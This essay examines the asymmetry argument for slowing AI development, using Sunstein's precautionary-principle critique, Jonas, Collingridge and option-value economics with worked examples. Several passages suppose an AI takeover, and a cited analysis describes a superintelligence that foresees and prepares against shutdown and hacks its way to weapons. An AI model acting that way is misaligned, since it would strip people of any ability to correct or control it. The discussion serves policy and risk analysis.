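# Is Too Much Caution Easier to Correct Than Too Much Haste? The Asymmetry Argument in AI Development

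## What is the argument, and which objection does it answer?

Supporters of the asymmetry argument think artificial intelligence should be developed more slowly than engineers could manage. They argue that a society can recover most of the benefits it missed through excess caution by speeding up later, but may lose the ability to correct its mistakes if it moves too fast. They use the argument mainly to answer the objection that delay also does permanent damage, so fear of such damage is no reason to prefer delay. Much the same debate took place earlier over environmental and medical regulation.

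Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, for instance because AI systems take control and people never regain it. A development pause is a deliberate halt to building more capable AI systems, usually while existing ones stay in use. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a detailed plan for such a pause. A coalition led by the United States and China would forbid training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The pause would last until developers could build superintelligence safely, which might take decades.

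An error of haste is developing or deploying a technology sooner than would have been best. Suppose a company trains a superintelligence whose goals nobody can check, when five more years of research would have made checking possible. The system pursues something its makers never intended and takes control. An error of excessive caution is delaying or forgoing a technology for longer than would have been best. Suppose governments halt large training runs for thirty years, although researchers solve the safety problem after five, and during the other twenty-five people die of diseases that AI-designed drugs would have cured. Nobody knows the best date beforehand, and a pause can end in either error because governments may lift it too early or too late.

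### Sunstein's objection

The standard form of the objection comes from Cass Sunstein, an American law professor who attacked the precautionary principle, the idea that regulators should act against a possible harm before scientists have established it. In *The Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein (2002) separates weak versions of the principle from strong ones. Under the weak version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, scientific uncertainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Sunstein does not object to this. A strong version requires regulation whenever an activity carries a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. His example is the 1998 Wingspread Declaration, which puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

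*Beyond the Precautionary Principle* argues that the strong version of the principle "leads in no direction at all", because regulation also creates risks and the principle therefore forbids regulation too. A slow drug regulator protects patients from badly tested medicines but also keeps good ones from them. A country that bans nuclear power will probably burn more coal. Expensive regulation can also cause deaths by making people poorer, since poorer people tend to be less healthy.

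His figures for arsenic in American drinking water show that a safety rule might cause more deaths than it prevents. Tightening the limit from 50 parts per billion to 10 would have cost over $200 million a year. On the worst-case estimate, the arsenic allowed under the old limit was killing more than 100 people a year, but the new limit might have saved as few as six. Some economists estimate that regulation causes as many as one death for every $7 million spent, and at that rate the rule could have caused up to 30 deaths. Sunstein endorses none of these numbers, but he only has to show that the rule might cause deaths, because the strong principle requires only a possible harm.

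None of this depends on irreversibility, so a defender might fall back on a narrower principle that covers only permanent harms. Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, partly agrees with that principle. He accepts that regulators who face an irreversible harm of unknown size should pay for an "option" to prevent it later, but he adds that sometimes every course of action risks irreversible harm, and that regulation may itself cause it. This is the symmetry objection, which holds that delay also causes irreversible losses, so irreversibility favours neither side. The objection clearly applies to AI. If a pause in development delays a treatment, nothing researchers learn during the pause can bring back the patients who died waiting for it.

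Sunstein's examples in these pieces are risks such as pesticides and global warming, and other people have applied the ideas to AI. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal paper, applies the precautionary principle to the existential threat from AI and cites Sunstein among the principle's critics. It leaves open at the outset whether the principle requires governments to regulate or only permits them to, and how much weight cost-benefit analysis should have in deciding this.

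Sunstein also explains why precaution seems to offer guidance when it gives none. People dislike losing what they have more than they like gaining something of equal worth. A machine takeover would be a loss, while a cure that arrives twenty years late is a forgone gain, which most people feel less. If the two errors seem different only for that reason, the asymmetry is a quirk of human psychology, and a defender of the argument has to show that it remains when the forgone cure is given full weight.

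### The reply in four premises

Defenders of delay in AI development can grant that it does great harm while denying that this harm is of the same kind as the harm haste could do. In the environmental debate, Resilience's *Why the precautionary principle doesn't cut both ways* argues that regulation may cause a temporary loss of wealth, while damage to the biosphere may cause the loss of civilization itself.

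1. The loss from excessive caution is bounded: a delay can cost only so much.
2. That loss is recoverable: later progress can make it good to those who bore it.
3. Haste can destroy the capacity to correct, meaning a society's continuing power to notice a mistake, change course and benefit from the change.
4. The loss of that capacity deserves extra weight, over and above the immediate harm that comes with it.

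So, other things equal, people who cannot tell which error they are about to make should lean towards caution. Premises 1 to 3 make up the asymmetry claim and are mostly factual. Premise 4 is a judgement about how to choose, and it does not follow from the facts alone.

Premise 1 fails if a long delay can itself end in permanent loss. A ban might become so entrenched that no later government could lift it, or a rival might use the delay to seize lasting control. Scher and colleagues, who want the halt, concede that it would open some paths to authoritarian rule, though they think the present course opens more. A pause may also increase the danger it is meant to reduce. In the mathematical model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a month's pause at the start of a period of rapid AI progress lowers cumulative hazard, the total risk run over time, by 0.117. The later the pause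 starts, the smaller the benefit, and from about month 16 a further month of pause does harm, because existing models are dangerous and little future hazard remains for new safety knowledge to prevent. This result depends on the model's assumptions, but it shows that waiting is not automatically safer.

Premise 2 is doubtful if anyone dies waiting, because the medical progress that humanity may later make up would come too late for them. How much this matters depends on whose losses count. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) takes the perspective of people who already exist, on which these deaths matter most, and leaves the impersonal perspective aside. The premise would also be weaker if history showed that societies seldom undo overcautious rules, since losses that people could recover in principle would then often be permanent in practice.

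The argument depends mostly on premise 3. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, considers four points at which people might still step in after a superintelligence exists: while it depends on humans for resources, before the economy is fully automated, before it gains access to weapons of mass destruction, and when they try to switch it off. It finds none of them promising. For example, a superintelligence could gain access to weapons by hacking, and could foresee an attempted shutdown and prepare for it. This reasoning assumes a system that is already hostile and vastly capable, so it supports premise 3 only if haste would produce such a system. If mistakes with AI are instead small and visible, with time to repair each before the next, premise 3 is false.

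Premise 4 risks double counting. A careful estimate of how bad an error of haste would be already includes everything that people could no longer fix afterwards, so adding extra weight would count the same loss twice. Some of that weight may be justified by what economists call quasi-option value, the extra value of not committing yet when one can act on what one learns in the meantime. This value is zero if one learns nothing by waiting. Sunstein is closer on this premise to the defenders of delay than to their critics, since he recommends giving something up to keep an option open.

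### Jonas and the priority of the bad prognosis

The German-born American philosopher Hans Jonas made an older argument of similar shape. In *Das Prinzip Verantwortung*, published in 1979, and other work, he held that technology had made human action so powerful that nobody could fully predict its effects. Earlier moral philosophy could ignore this problem because the effects of human action used to be local. Jonas's *Technology and Responsibility* (1980) describes the combination of irreversibility and magnitude as a new factor in ethics, because effects accumulate and change the situation in which later people have to act.

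From this he drew the rule, "put primitively", that people should listen to the prophecy of doom more than to the prophecy of salvation (German text, excerpted in Gabriel's *Hans Jonas Textblatt 1*, 2018). *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'* (Dinneen, 2014) quotes the English edition, which gives two reasons for the rule, the size of the stakes and the weakness of human foresight. The rule rests on the axiom that nobody may ever stake "the existence or the essence of man as a whole" on an action.

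Jonas held that someone may, in some circumstances, risk everything other people have, for those people's sake, to avert the greatest evil, but never to bring about the greatest good. He thought this exception does not cover the great ventures of technology, because they aim to keep improving on what people have already achieved, not to relieve something intolerable. An advocate of fast AI development could dispute this. If the daily toll of disease and ageing counts as intolerable, then a technology that might end it looks more like rescue than improvement, and Jonas's exception may cover it.

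According to Dinneen, scholars generally credit Jonas with the theoretical foundation of the precautionary principle, though he never used the term. Bertrand Guillaume (2019), in *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution*, questions the attribution and distinguishes two kinds of precaution, which bears on Sunstein's objection. The strong principle Sunstein criticizes covers any possible harm, so it can lead to paralysis over arsenic limits and drug trials. Jonas's axiom applies only when all of humanity is at stake, which is not the case with an arsenic limit. The paralysis returns if humanity could perish for lack of AI as well as because of it. Jonas would then face two prophecies of doom, and his rule does not rank them.

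Jonas's rule is also stricter, because it forbids the gamble outright, while the asymmetry argument is only a tiebreaker between otherwise equal options.

### Likelihood, size and correctability

A person can listen to a prophecy of doom without believing it. Jonas himself said that people make such a prophecy to prevent it from coming true, in a remark quoted in *Technology Philosophy and Faith* (Claremont Review of Books). Likewise, a person can accept the asymmetry claim without deciding which error is more probable or which has the bigger worst case. Advocates of delay often make all three claims together, and Scher and colleagues do so within a few pages. They think developers are not on track to solve alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals its makers intend, before superintelligence arrives, which is a claim about likelihood. They call even a 10 percent chance of extinction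 unacceptable, a judgment that rests on the size of the harm. They also expect the hardest alignment problems to appear at a level of capability where humanity could not recover from failure. Only this last claim is part of the asymmetry argument, as its third premise.

| | The technology is safe | The technology is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| **Proceed** | Benefits arrive early | Error of haste: harm, perhaps with nobody left able to correct it |
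| **Wait** | Error of excessive caution: benefits arrive late | Harm averted |

Likelihood concerns the columns, which separate a safe technology from a dangerous one. Size concerns how bad the two error cells are. The asymmetry concerns how easily a society can leave those cells. A society that pauses and then discovers that the technology is safe (lower left) can lift its pause and move up, though it will be late and somewhat poorer. If a society goes ahead and then discovers the danger (upper right), it may be unable to move down.

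A little algebra keeps the three apart. Let *p* be the probability that the technology is dangerous, *H* the harm from an error of haste and *C* the cost of an error of excessive caution, both before any repair. Let *r_H* and *r_C* be the shares of those losses that later action makes good. If a wait that turns out to have been justified counts as costless, waiting has the lower expected loss when

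*p* × *H* × (1 − *r_H*) > (1 − *p*) × *C* × (1 − *r_C*).

In an invented example, *p* = 0.1 and *H* and *C* are both 100, so harm from haste is unlikely and no larger than the cost of delay. If later action can repair neither loss, proceeding risks 10 and waiting risks 90, so proceeding is better. If later progress can instead make good 95 percent of the cost of delay but none of the harm from haste, proceeding still risks 10 but waiting risks only 4.5, so waiting is better. Proceeding becomes better again if *r_C*, the recoverable share of the cost of delay, falls below about 89 percent. In these terms, the symmetry objection is the claim that *r_C* is well below 1. The formula leaves out premise 4 because *H* covers only the harm from one mistake, not the later mistakes that people could no longer correct.

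A larger disaster can be easier to correct than a smaller one. Scher and colleagues list wars, engineered pathogens and mass cyberattacks among the possible results of advanced AI, and judge that humanity could probably survive even unprecedented catastrophes of these kinds. Survivors could still change course. A world in which AI systems kept everyone comfortable but allowed nobody any further say might contain far less suffering than a pandemic, yet leave people no way to change it. Both outcomes might be called "irreversible", a word with several meanings.

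The conclusion therefore depends on the phrase "other things equal", where the other things are likelihood and size. Someone can fully accept the asymmetry and still favour speed. If the stakes are again equal and 95 percent of the loss from delay is recoverable, proceeding is better whenever the chance that the technology is dangerous is below about 5 percent.

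## What makes an error correctable?

Every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time runs in only one direction. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) gives the example of an oil project in Alaska that starts five years late. A company can still drill for the oil, but nobody can have it during the years when it would otherwise have been on sale. Whether an act counts as reversible also depends on how narrowly one describes it, and any act is irreversible if the description is narrow enough. For example, a government can tear up a highway it has built, but it can't undo having used that piece of land for a highway this May.

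In this loose sense, the symmetry objection is true but trivial. Delay uses up time that can't be recovered, but so does every other activity, including haste. Defenders of delay can't use the loose sense to support their case either, so both sides need a narrower one. It must require more than permanence, since losing a wisdom tooth is permanent but, as Sunstein points out, hardly calls for special precautions.

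*The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes* (Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues, 2025) examined 91 articles that made substantial use of these concepts and found that about three quarters did not define them. It also found two usages. Some scientists call a change irreversible if it can't be undone within a period people care about, such as a century, even if nature might undo it in ten thousand years. Others mean that the change can never be undone, as with extinction.

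### Lost flexibility and lost uniqueness

Sunstein suggests that people who worry about irreversible environmental harm have one of two things in mind. One is an idea from economics about flexibility, in which a decision is irreversible if the people who made it cannot back out cheaply when they learn more. A company that buys bonds can sell them, but it cannot recover what it spent on advertising. Office computers fall in between, because they resell for much less than they cost.

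Sunstein bases his advice to regulators on this conception. He thinks they should spend money or take precautions now to keep the option of preventing a harm later, and he calls what they give up an "irreversibility premium". If the harm turns out to be trivial, they have given up the premium for an option they never use. He thinks the conception fits climate change best, because some greenhouse gases stay in the air for centuries. A later paper, *Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2010), applies the same ideas to medicine, including the overuse of antibiotics. Doctors who use a drug so freely that bacteria become resistant lose the option of using it when they need it more.

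The other conception comes from environmental ethics and concerns things that nothing can replace. People who call a species' extinction irreversible mean that money is the wrong kind of thing to replace it with, not just that compensation would be expensive. Similarly, an artificial channel would not replace a wild river, because people value the river partly for its origins and history. Sunstein adds that a unique thing need not be infinitely valuable. For example, parents take some precautions to protect their children but decline others.

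Regulators should treat the loss of something unique as a distinct and serious kind of loss, but this doesn't determine which policy to choose, because irreplaceable things may be at risk on both sides of a decision. Either choice can also reduce flexibility, since a country that cuts its emissions spends capital it cannot get back. Sunstein concludes that regulators then have to compare how likely and how large the losses are on each side.

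The two sides of the argument about AI rely mostly on different conceptions of irreversibility. The death of a patient during a pause in development is clearly a unique loss, but it leaves society as free as before to end the pause. An AI takeover would destroy society's freedom to change course, even if it left everyone alive and comfortable. The claims that delay is irreversible and that haste is irreversible may therefore both be right, and Sunstein offers no way to weigh the two kinds of loss against each other.

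### Undoing, making good, and staying able to correct

Sunstein's conceptions describe what people lose. The asymmetry argument also depends on what they can do afterwards, and here the word "reversible" runs together three questions:

- Can anyone undo the act?
- Can anyone make good the loss to those who bore it?
- Does the capacity to correct survive?

A country can stop using nuclear power without being able to undo its effects. In *Reflections on the Reversibility of Nuclear Energy Technologies*, Bergen (2017) studied the technology's history in India, France and the United States and proposed two conditions for calling a technology reversible. A society must be able to stop developing and deploying it, and to undo its bad results. Closing every reactor would meet the first condition, but the waste would still need managing for thousands of years. Bergen treats reversibility as a matter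 of degree that varies with the technology and the country.

Verbruggen (2013), in *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making*, likewise separates revoking an action from restoring what a system used to do. The cost of revoking an action changes over time. Restoration also depends on how long the effects last and whether a substitute exists, which depends on whether people wanted the thing itself or only what it did. For example, a commuter whose train line closes may be content with an equally fast bus, but a bereaved family wants the person back.

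A repair may be possible but inadequate. In *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, Sunstein (2018) counts a loss as irreparable if nothing can restore the earlier state or if the available remedies are not enough. He adds that outsiders may never know whether they are enough. Suppose a patient waits five extra years in pain for a treatment, then recovers and receives compensation. An official can check that the treatment worked and the money arrived, but only the patient can say whether this makes up for the five years.

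A society can keep its capacity to correct errors even after a disaster that nobody can undo or compensate for. After a plane crash, investigators cannot bring back the passengers, but they can find the faulty part and have airlines replace it in all their other aircraft. If a society loses that capacity, it can no longer correct later errors either, even unrelated ones. The loss can also be partial. A country that spends most of its savings repairing the damage from one flood has less left for the next, so damage it could once have repaired becomes permanent.

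### What correction requires

For a society to correct an error, somebody must notice it while there is still time to act, somebody must be both able and willing to act, and people must be able to bear the burden of acting. If any of these conditions fails, the error remains, even if it is reversible in principle.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why people so often fail to prevent a technology's harmful effects. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) sets out his reasoning. To avoid harmful effects, people must know about them and be able to change the technology. Early on, they can change it easily but do not know enough about the harm to justify doing so. By the time they know, change has become expensive and slow. Collingridge called this the dilemma of control.

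Collingridge's example is the car. In 1908 governments and manufacturers could easily have changed how people built and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. Now everyone knows about the harm, but change is hard because so much else depends on the car. He called this entrenchment, which happens when technologies come to depend on one another, so that changing one means changing many.

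More laboratory research may not make up for how little is known about a technology early on. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on the dilemma, points out that a young technology is still changing, and that its effects become evident only as people deploy it widely and build it into their economic and social lives. The article lists risks from "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities" among those that have proved harder to manage, and that description fits general-purpose AI fairly well.

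Besides entrenchment, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) describes several other obstacles identified in Collingridge's work. Experts attached to a technology may shield it from criticism, and a field may depend too heavily on a few of them. In the 1930s, for example, a scientist named Kehoe was the leading authority on lead in the environment, and his findings established a mistaken limit for safe exposure. Firms or countries competing to be best at one technology also stop looking at alternatives. Large projects such as nuclear plants, irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle took a long time to build and tied up a lot of capital, so design mistakes were slow and expensive to fix.

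People may also be unwilling to correct a mistake even when they can. Sunstein discusses a 1989 American case in which Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, considered when courts should halt a building project until officials had properly studied its environmental effects. Breyer saw a risk in letting the work continue in the meantime, because officials are reluctant to tear down what they have already built. They would keep their legal power to cancel the project but become less and less likely to use it.

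Collingridge advised people to choose decisions that are easy to correct, since he did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. If such a decision is wrong, the mistake is quick and cheap to discover, does little damage, and is cheap to fix. An electricity company, for example, might build many small power stations instead of a few very large ones, so that it can change its plans after the first few if the design is bad. When nobody knows in advance what a remedy would cost, Collingridge preferred options with low fixed costs, because less money is lost if the decision is wrong. He accepted that such flexibility is usually expensive. The company with many small stations gives up economies of scale.

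Croy's main criticism is that nobody can tell how much to spend on flexibility. In 1908, nobody could have predicted air pollution from cars or estimated the cost of monitoring it, so the same ignorance that makes flexibility attractive also makes its cost hard to estimate. Knowing that some mistakes are certain doesn't justify spending heavily to guard against them, because they may be rare or trivial. If a problem is urgent, as with the search for a cure for AIDS, a less flexible route may be just as reasonable or more so. Croy takes a more moderate view, in which some effects are more predictable than others. The effects of the electric car in 1990, for example, were much easier to forecast than those of the petrol car in 1908. On this view, developers should keep some correctable options among the ones they pursue, but not all of them need to be correctable.

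I think this criticism seriously weakens any version of the asymmetry argument that starts from ignorance alone. Without at least rough evidence that haste with AI could lead to grave mistakes, its supporters cannot explain why correctability justifies the losses from a pause.

Collingridge's test also applies to a pause. Lifting one may take only a vote, but somebody must first notice that it was a mistake, and an unnecessary pause causes no obvious event, such as an explosion or crash, to reveal it. The people an earlier cure would have saved cannot be distinguished from everyone else who died. Agencies and treaties can also become entrenched, sometimes by design. Sunstein mentions that people may want to give up flexibility, as Ulysses did when he had his crew tie him to the mast. Governments might likewise make an AI treaty hard to leave so that none of them is tempted to cheat. That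 would make the pause more dependable but also harder to end if it turned out to be a mistake.

### Bounded losses that nobody repays

The asymmetry claim describes the losses from excessive caution as bounded and recoverable, which are separate properties. Suppose a needless ten-year delay holds back a treatment that would save 1,000 people a year. The delay causes 10,000 deaths. These deaths stop when the delay ends, so the loss is bounded, but the people who died can't be brought back, so none of the loss is recoverable. In the notation used earlier, *C* is 10,000 lives and *r_C* is zero.

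Conversely, a loss can be recoverable but have no fixed limit. If an employer withholds wages, the debt grows for as long as the withholding lasts, but the employer can repay all of it with interest at any time while the workers are alive.

Recovery and compensation are easiest to confuse in the case of economic growth. A country might adopt AI ten years late, then grow unusually fast and, after another twenty years, reach the income it would have had anyway. Its income would have recovered, but its people would have been poorer for thirty years than they needed to be. To compensate them, income would have to rise above its original path for a time, and the extra would have to go to those who had gone short. The European Union's *Directive 2004/35/CE* (2004) on environmental damage also separates the two. It provides for "primary remediation", which restores the damaged resource, and "compensatory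 remediation", which makes up for the losses until the resource recovers.

It also matters who is compensated. Sunstein warns that the burden of keeping an option open may fall mostly on those least able to bear it. He gives the example of genetic engineering, which carries some irreversible risks but is likely to benefit poor countries most. If caution holds the technology back and later progress enriches other people, national or global totals may recover fully even though those who bore the loss received nothing.

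The loss from delay is bounded only if the delay eventually ends, because a steady loss grows with every year. Someone must be able and willing to end the delay, so premise 1 depends on the capacity to correct, just as premise 3 does. A bounded loss can also be very large, as the estimated toll of a long delay to medical progress could be.

### Five outcomes compared

The table shows how five outcomes rate on the three questions. A lead is the time a rival would need to reach the front-runner's present capability. A model is publicly released when its developer publishes its weights, the numbers set during training, so that anyone can copy and run it.

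| Outcome | Can anyone undo the act? | Can anyone make good the loss? | Does the capacity to correct survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A postponed product | Yes, by releasing it | Mostly, if buyers can still use it and receive something for the wait | Yes |
| A patient who dies before a cure | No; ending the delay helps only later patients | No | Yes |
| A lost technological lead | Partly; work can resume, but the rival keeps what it has learned | Sometimes, by overtaking the rival | Usually, unless the rival gains lasting control |
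| A publicly released model | No, once other people have copies | It depends on the harm: stolen money yes, deaths no | Usually, unless the model is capable enough to threaten it |
| Human extinction | No | No | No |

The asymmetry looks obvious if one compares only a postponed product with human extinction. A patient who dies waiting for a delayed cure is a harder case for defenders of delay, because the loss caused by caution is permanent. They can reply that society can still speed up the next cure. Although this does not make the death recoverable, it answers the charge that delay is as uncorrectable as extinction.

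The released model poses a different problem for defenders of delay. Its developer cannot recall the copies, so people often call such a release irreversible. But if criminals use the model to break into computers, engineers can still fix the vulnerable software and governments can still change the law. Premise 3 therefore doesn't follow from the fact that nobody can undo a release. To establish it, defenders of delay would have to show that a mistake with AI could disable the people who would otherwise respond to it, which depends on how capable the system is and how fast the damage spreads.

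Of the outcomes of caution in the table, only a lost lead might also end the ability to correct errors. If it did, premise 3 would still be true of haste but would no longer be a reason to prefer caution.

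## How much is it worth to keep a choice open?

Premise 4 of the asymmetry argument gives extra weight to losing the capacity to correct. Economists have worked out how large that weight should be in simple cases. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher 1974) considers what a government should do with a natural area whose value it does not yet know. In Sunstein's account, the authorities must either keep a redwood forest for recreation or open it to clear-cut logging. If they keep the forest, they can still allow logging later, but they cannot restore the forest once it is logged. Authorities who expect to learn more about the costs and benefits should therefore count the lost option as one of the costs of logging. The French economist Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year.

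The OECD describes quasi-option value as the value of the information people gain by delaying an irreversible commitment. The "quasi" distinguishes it from option value, an older idea in economics, which is what people who dislike risk would pay to be sure of having something available later, such as a park they may never visit. Quasi-option value is more like the value of an unopened gold mine. An investor may buy land that contains gold even though mining it would lose money now, because the owner can start mining if the costs fall.

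### A two-period example

Suppose a government can allow a new technology now or wait for one period. With probability 0.9 the technology is safe and brings a gain of 100. With probability 0.1 it is dangerous and causes a loss of 500 that nobody can undo. Allowing it now has an expected value of 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40.

Waiting cuts the gain to 90, since people enjoy the benefits for less time. If the government learns nothing during the wait and then goes ahead, the result is worth 0.9 × 90 − 0.1 × 500 = 31, which is 9 less than going ahead immediately. If the government learns for certain whether the technology is safe, it goes ahead only in the safe case, and waiting is worth 0.9 × 90 = 81.

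| Choice | Result if safe (probability 0.9) | Result if dangerous (probability 0.1) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead now | 100 | −500 | 40 |
| Wait, learn nothing, go ahead | 90 | −500 | 31 |
| Wait, learn the truth, then choose | 90 | 0 | 81 |

The quasi-option value is how much learning adds to the value of waiting, or 81 − 31 = 50. This equals the expected loss the government can avoid by learning, a 0.1 chance of losing 500.

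Arrow's co-author later gave the general formula. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, lets θ stand for the facts that nobody knows yet. If B(0, θ) and B(1, θ) are the later payoffs from holding back and from going ahead, then

quasi-option value = E[max{B(0, θ), B(1, θ)}] − max{E[B(0, θ)], E[B(1, θ)]},

where E means the average over everything the facts might turn out to be. The term before the minus sign is the average result of learning the facts and then picking the better action. The term after it is the result of picking whichever action is better on average. In the example these are 81 and 31.

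The value is never negative, because people who know the facts can always make the choice they would have made without them. It is zero if no possible news would change their decision. It doesn't depend on disliking risk, since a government that cared only about averages would still prefer 81 to 31. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, replaced unknown future benefits with their averages, which leaves out the value of learning.

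One period of waiting may well not reveal the truth. Let *L* be the probability that the government learns it in time, and suppose that otherwise the government goes ahead anyway. Waiting is then worth 31 + 50*L*, which exceeds the 40 from going ahead immediately when *L* is above 0.18. This threshold is the loss from delay divided by the quasi-option value, 9/50. If waiting cut the gain to 80 instead of 90, the loss from delay would be 18 and *L* would have to exceed 0.36.

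The government must also be able and willing to use what it learns. Suppose the truth emerges half the time, but when the news is bad the government acts on it only one time in three, perhaps because companies have already invested heavily. Waiting is then worth about 39, slightly less than going ahead. A pause followed by a launch that nobody can stop is close to the middle row of the table, however much researchers discover in the meantime.

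### The price of a wait

Waiting for the truth is worth 50 to the government in the example, but the delay costs 9, so the net gain is 41. Economists who study business investment usually work with the net figure. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, who developed that approach, asked how much a firm gains from being able to postpone an investment it could make today. Fisher presents their measure and quasi-option value as equivalent, but this holds only if waiting would be the better choice even without learning, and here it would not be. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) explains that quasi-option value measures what learning is worth once people have decided to preserve something, while the Dixit–Pindyck value measures the net benefit of preserving it. In the example, the quasi-option value is 50, which is the most the government should pay for a fully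 informative wait, and the Dixit–Pindyck value is 41.

This answers part of the worry that premise 4 counts the same loss twice. The 81 in the table already includes the value of learning, so adding another 50 for irreversibility would count that value twice. The extra weight is justified only to correct a calculation that treats the choice as now or never and values waiting at 31.

In this example, irreversibility affects the size of the final loss. Suppose the government could shut down a dangerous technology soon after launch, reducing the loss from 500 to 50. Going ahead now would be worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 50 = 85, which is more than waiting would be worth even if it gave perfect information. Going ahead would also be better for any other loss below 90. For the same reason, people would take more care before marrying where divorce is difficult than where it is easy. The case for giving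 up some benefits to wait with AI therefore depends on premise 3, that acting too hastily could do great damage that nobody could stop in time.

Even then, the value of keeping the choice open is limited. If waiting shrank the gain from 100 to 40, a wait that revealed the truth would be worth only 36, and the government should go ahead despite a 10 percent chance of irreversible harm. Under a rule against irreversible steps, it would have to wait no matter how much of the gain it lost. Jonas's ban on staking the existence of humanity is such a rule, and the economics of option value does not support it.

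Defenders of delay may fairly object that the loss from AI could be far greater than five times the gain. But a larger loss makes quasi-option value less important to their case. Once the loss exceeds 900, going ahead now has a negative expected value, so a government would hold back even if it expected to learn nothing. Learning would still be valuable, but mainly because it might show that the technology was safe and allow people to have the benefits. The premium for flexibility changes the decision only when going ahead looks worthwhile on present evidence but might still turn out to be a grave mistake.

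The arguments so far treat the choice as all or nothing. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) found that some conclusions about option value need modifying when people can develop land to any degree. AI policy also has intermediate choices. For example, a government could allow training runs up to a certain size, which would give people some of the benefits while postponing the riskiest step.

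### The Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle

Sunstein applies this reasoning to law in his Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, which advises regulators to pay to keep their options open. He later described this as paying a premium to freeze the status quo while people acquire new information, which also describes a pause in AI development fairly well.

American environmental law already contains something similar. Under the National Environmental Policy Act, an agency that wants to drill in Alaska or license a nuclear plant must first publish a statement of the environmental effects, including any "irreversible and irretrievable commitments of resources". Sunstein notes that these statements can be burdensome and costly to prepare. The public pays for a better-informed decision, but the law still allows the agency to go ahead once it has considered the effects.

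Sunstein quotes Fisher's three conditions for when such a premium is justified. The future costs and benefits must be uncertain, the uncertainty must be likely to shrink with time, and at least one of the alternatives must be irreversible. The reversible alternative then has the extra value. The principle is easy to apply to the redwoods because keeping the forest closes off very little, but it is much less helpful when both alternatives close something off.

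Climate change shows the difficulty. Richard Posner, an American judge, argued that modest cuts in emissions now would buy an option to slow or stop global warming later at lower cost. Sunstein replies that the capital spent on those cuts is also lost for good. "We are often dealing, then, with irreversibilities, not irreversibility," he writes. The option argument alone therefore can't determine whether to make the cuts. Sunstein still favours greater investment in cutting emissions because he judges the losses from climate change to be worse.

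### When waiting is irreversible too

In the example so far, the government can still choose freely after waiting. Suppose instead that, with probability *q*, it loses the chance to have the technology while it waits. For AI, *q* might be the probability that a ban becomes permanent or that a rival moves first.

If losing the chance leaves the government with neither the gain nor the harm, a wait that reveals the truth is worth 81 × (1 − *q*). Waiting is then better than going ahead now if *q* is below about 0.51. If the truth emerges only half the time, waiting is worth 56 × (1 − *q*), and *q* must be below about 0.29. Waiting can therefore be the right choice even when it is quite likely to end in permanent loss, as long as all that is lost is benefits people never receive.

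The limit is much lower if losing the chance also brings the loss of 500. With a fully informative wait, the government then risks 581 for a net gain of 41, compared with 81 for the same gain in the milder case. The wait is worth 81 × (1 − *q*) − 500*q*, which exceeds 40 only while *q* is below about 0.07. If the truth emerges half the time, the limit is about 0.03.

Going ahead now carries a 10 percent chance of losing 500. Waiting is better only if its own chance of that loss is somewhat below 10 percent, because waiting also delays the benefits and sometimes forfeits them. The gap is small, so the decision depends mostly on which choice is more likely to lead to the loss.

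A critic of the asymmetry argument therefore gains little by showing that a pause might permanently deprive people of some benefits. Someone who believes that *q* is between 0.05 and 0.2 should still choose a fully informative wait in the mild case, whatever the true value in that range, but in the severe case the right choice depends on which end of the range *q* is at. The critic has a much stronger objection if a pause could itself lead to a catastrophe, even an unlikely one.

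Small annual risks also add up during a long wait. If the chance of losing everything is 1 percent a year, the cumulative risk passes 7 percent in the eighth year. A pause of two or three years could therefore be worthwhile when a ten-year pause would not be, even before counting the extra benefits the longer pause would postpone.

### Sunk costs against accumulated emissions

Climate economists have spent decades studying a choice that is hard to reverse either way, because past emissions are hard to remove and money spent on avoiding emissions is hard to recover. For example, a power company that installs equipment to clean its exhaust has wasted that money if scientists later find that the pollution was fairly harmless.

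The word "waiting" can mislead readers who come to this from AI, because waiting is the cautious choice in AI policy but means continuing to emit in climate policy, where the cautious choice is to spend money now on cutting emissions. Emissions therefore correspond to AI development, and the cost of cutting them corresponds to what people give up during a pause.

Many economists thought Arrow, Fisher and Henry had shown that governments should cut emissions more if they expect to learn more about the damage. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, considered both kinds of irreversibility together. A government that expects to learn more may want to emit less today, to avoid environmental damage it could not reverse, but it may also want to invest less in pollution control, to avoid buying equipment that turns out to be useless.

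*Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998) describes an earlier, three-period version of Kolstad's model. The pollution never disappears, and between the first two periods people become less uncertain about how much they would gain from having less of it. If cutting emissions involves no sunk cost, people should emit less at the start the faster they learn, which agrees with Arrow and Fisher. If some of the cost is sunk, faster learning may justify either more or less pollution at the start. Kolstad obtained the same general result with two periods.

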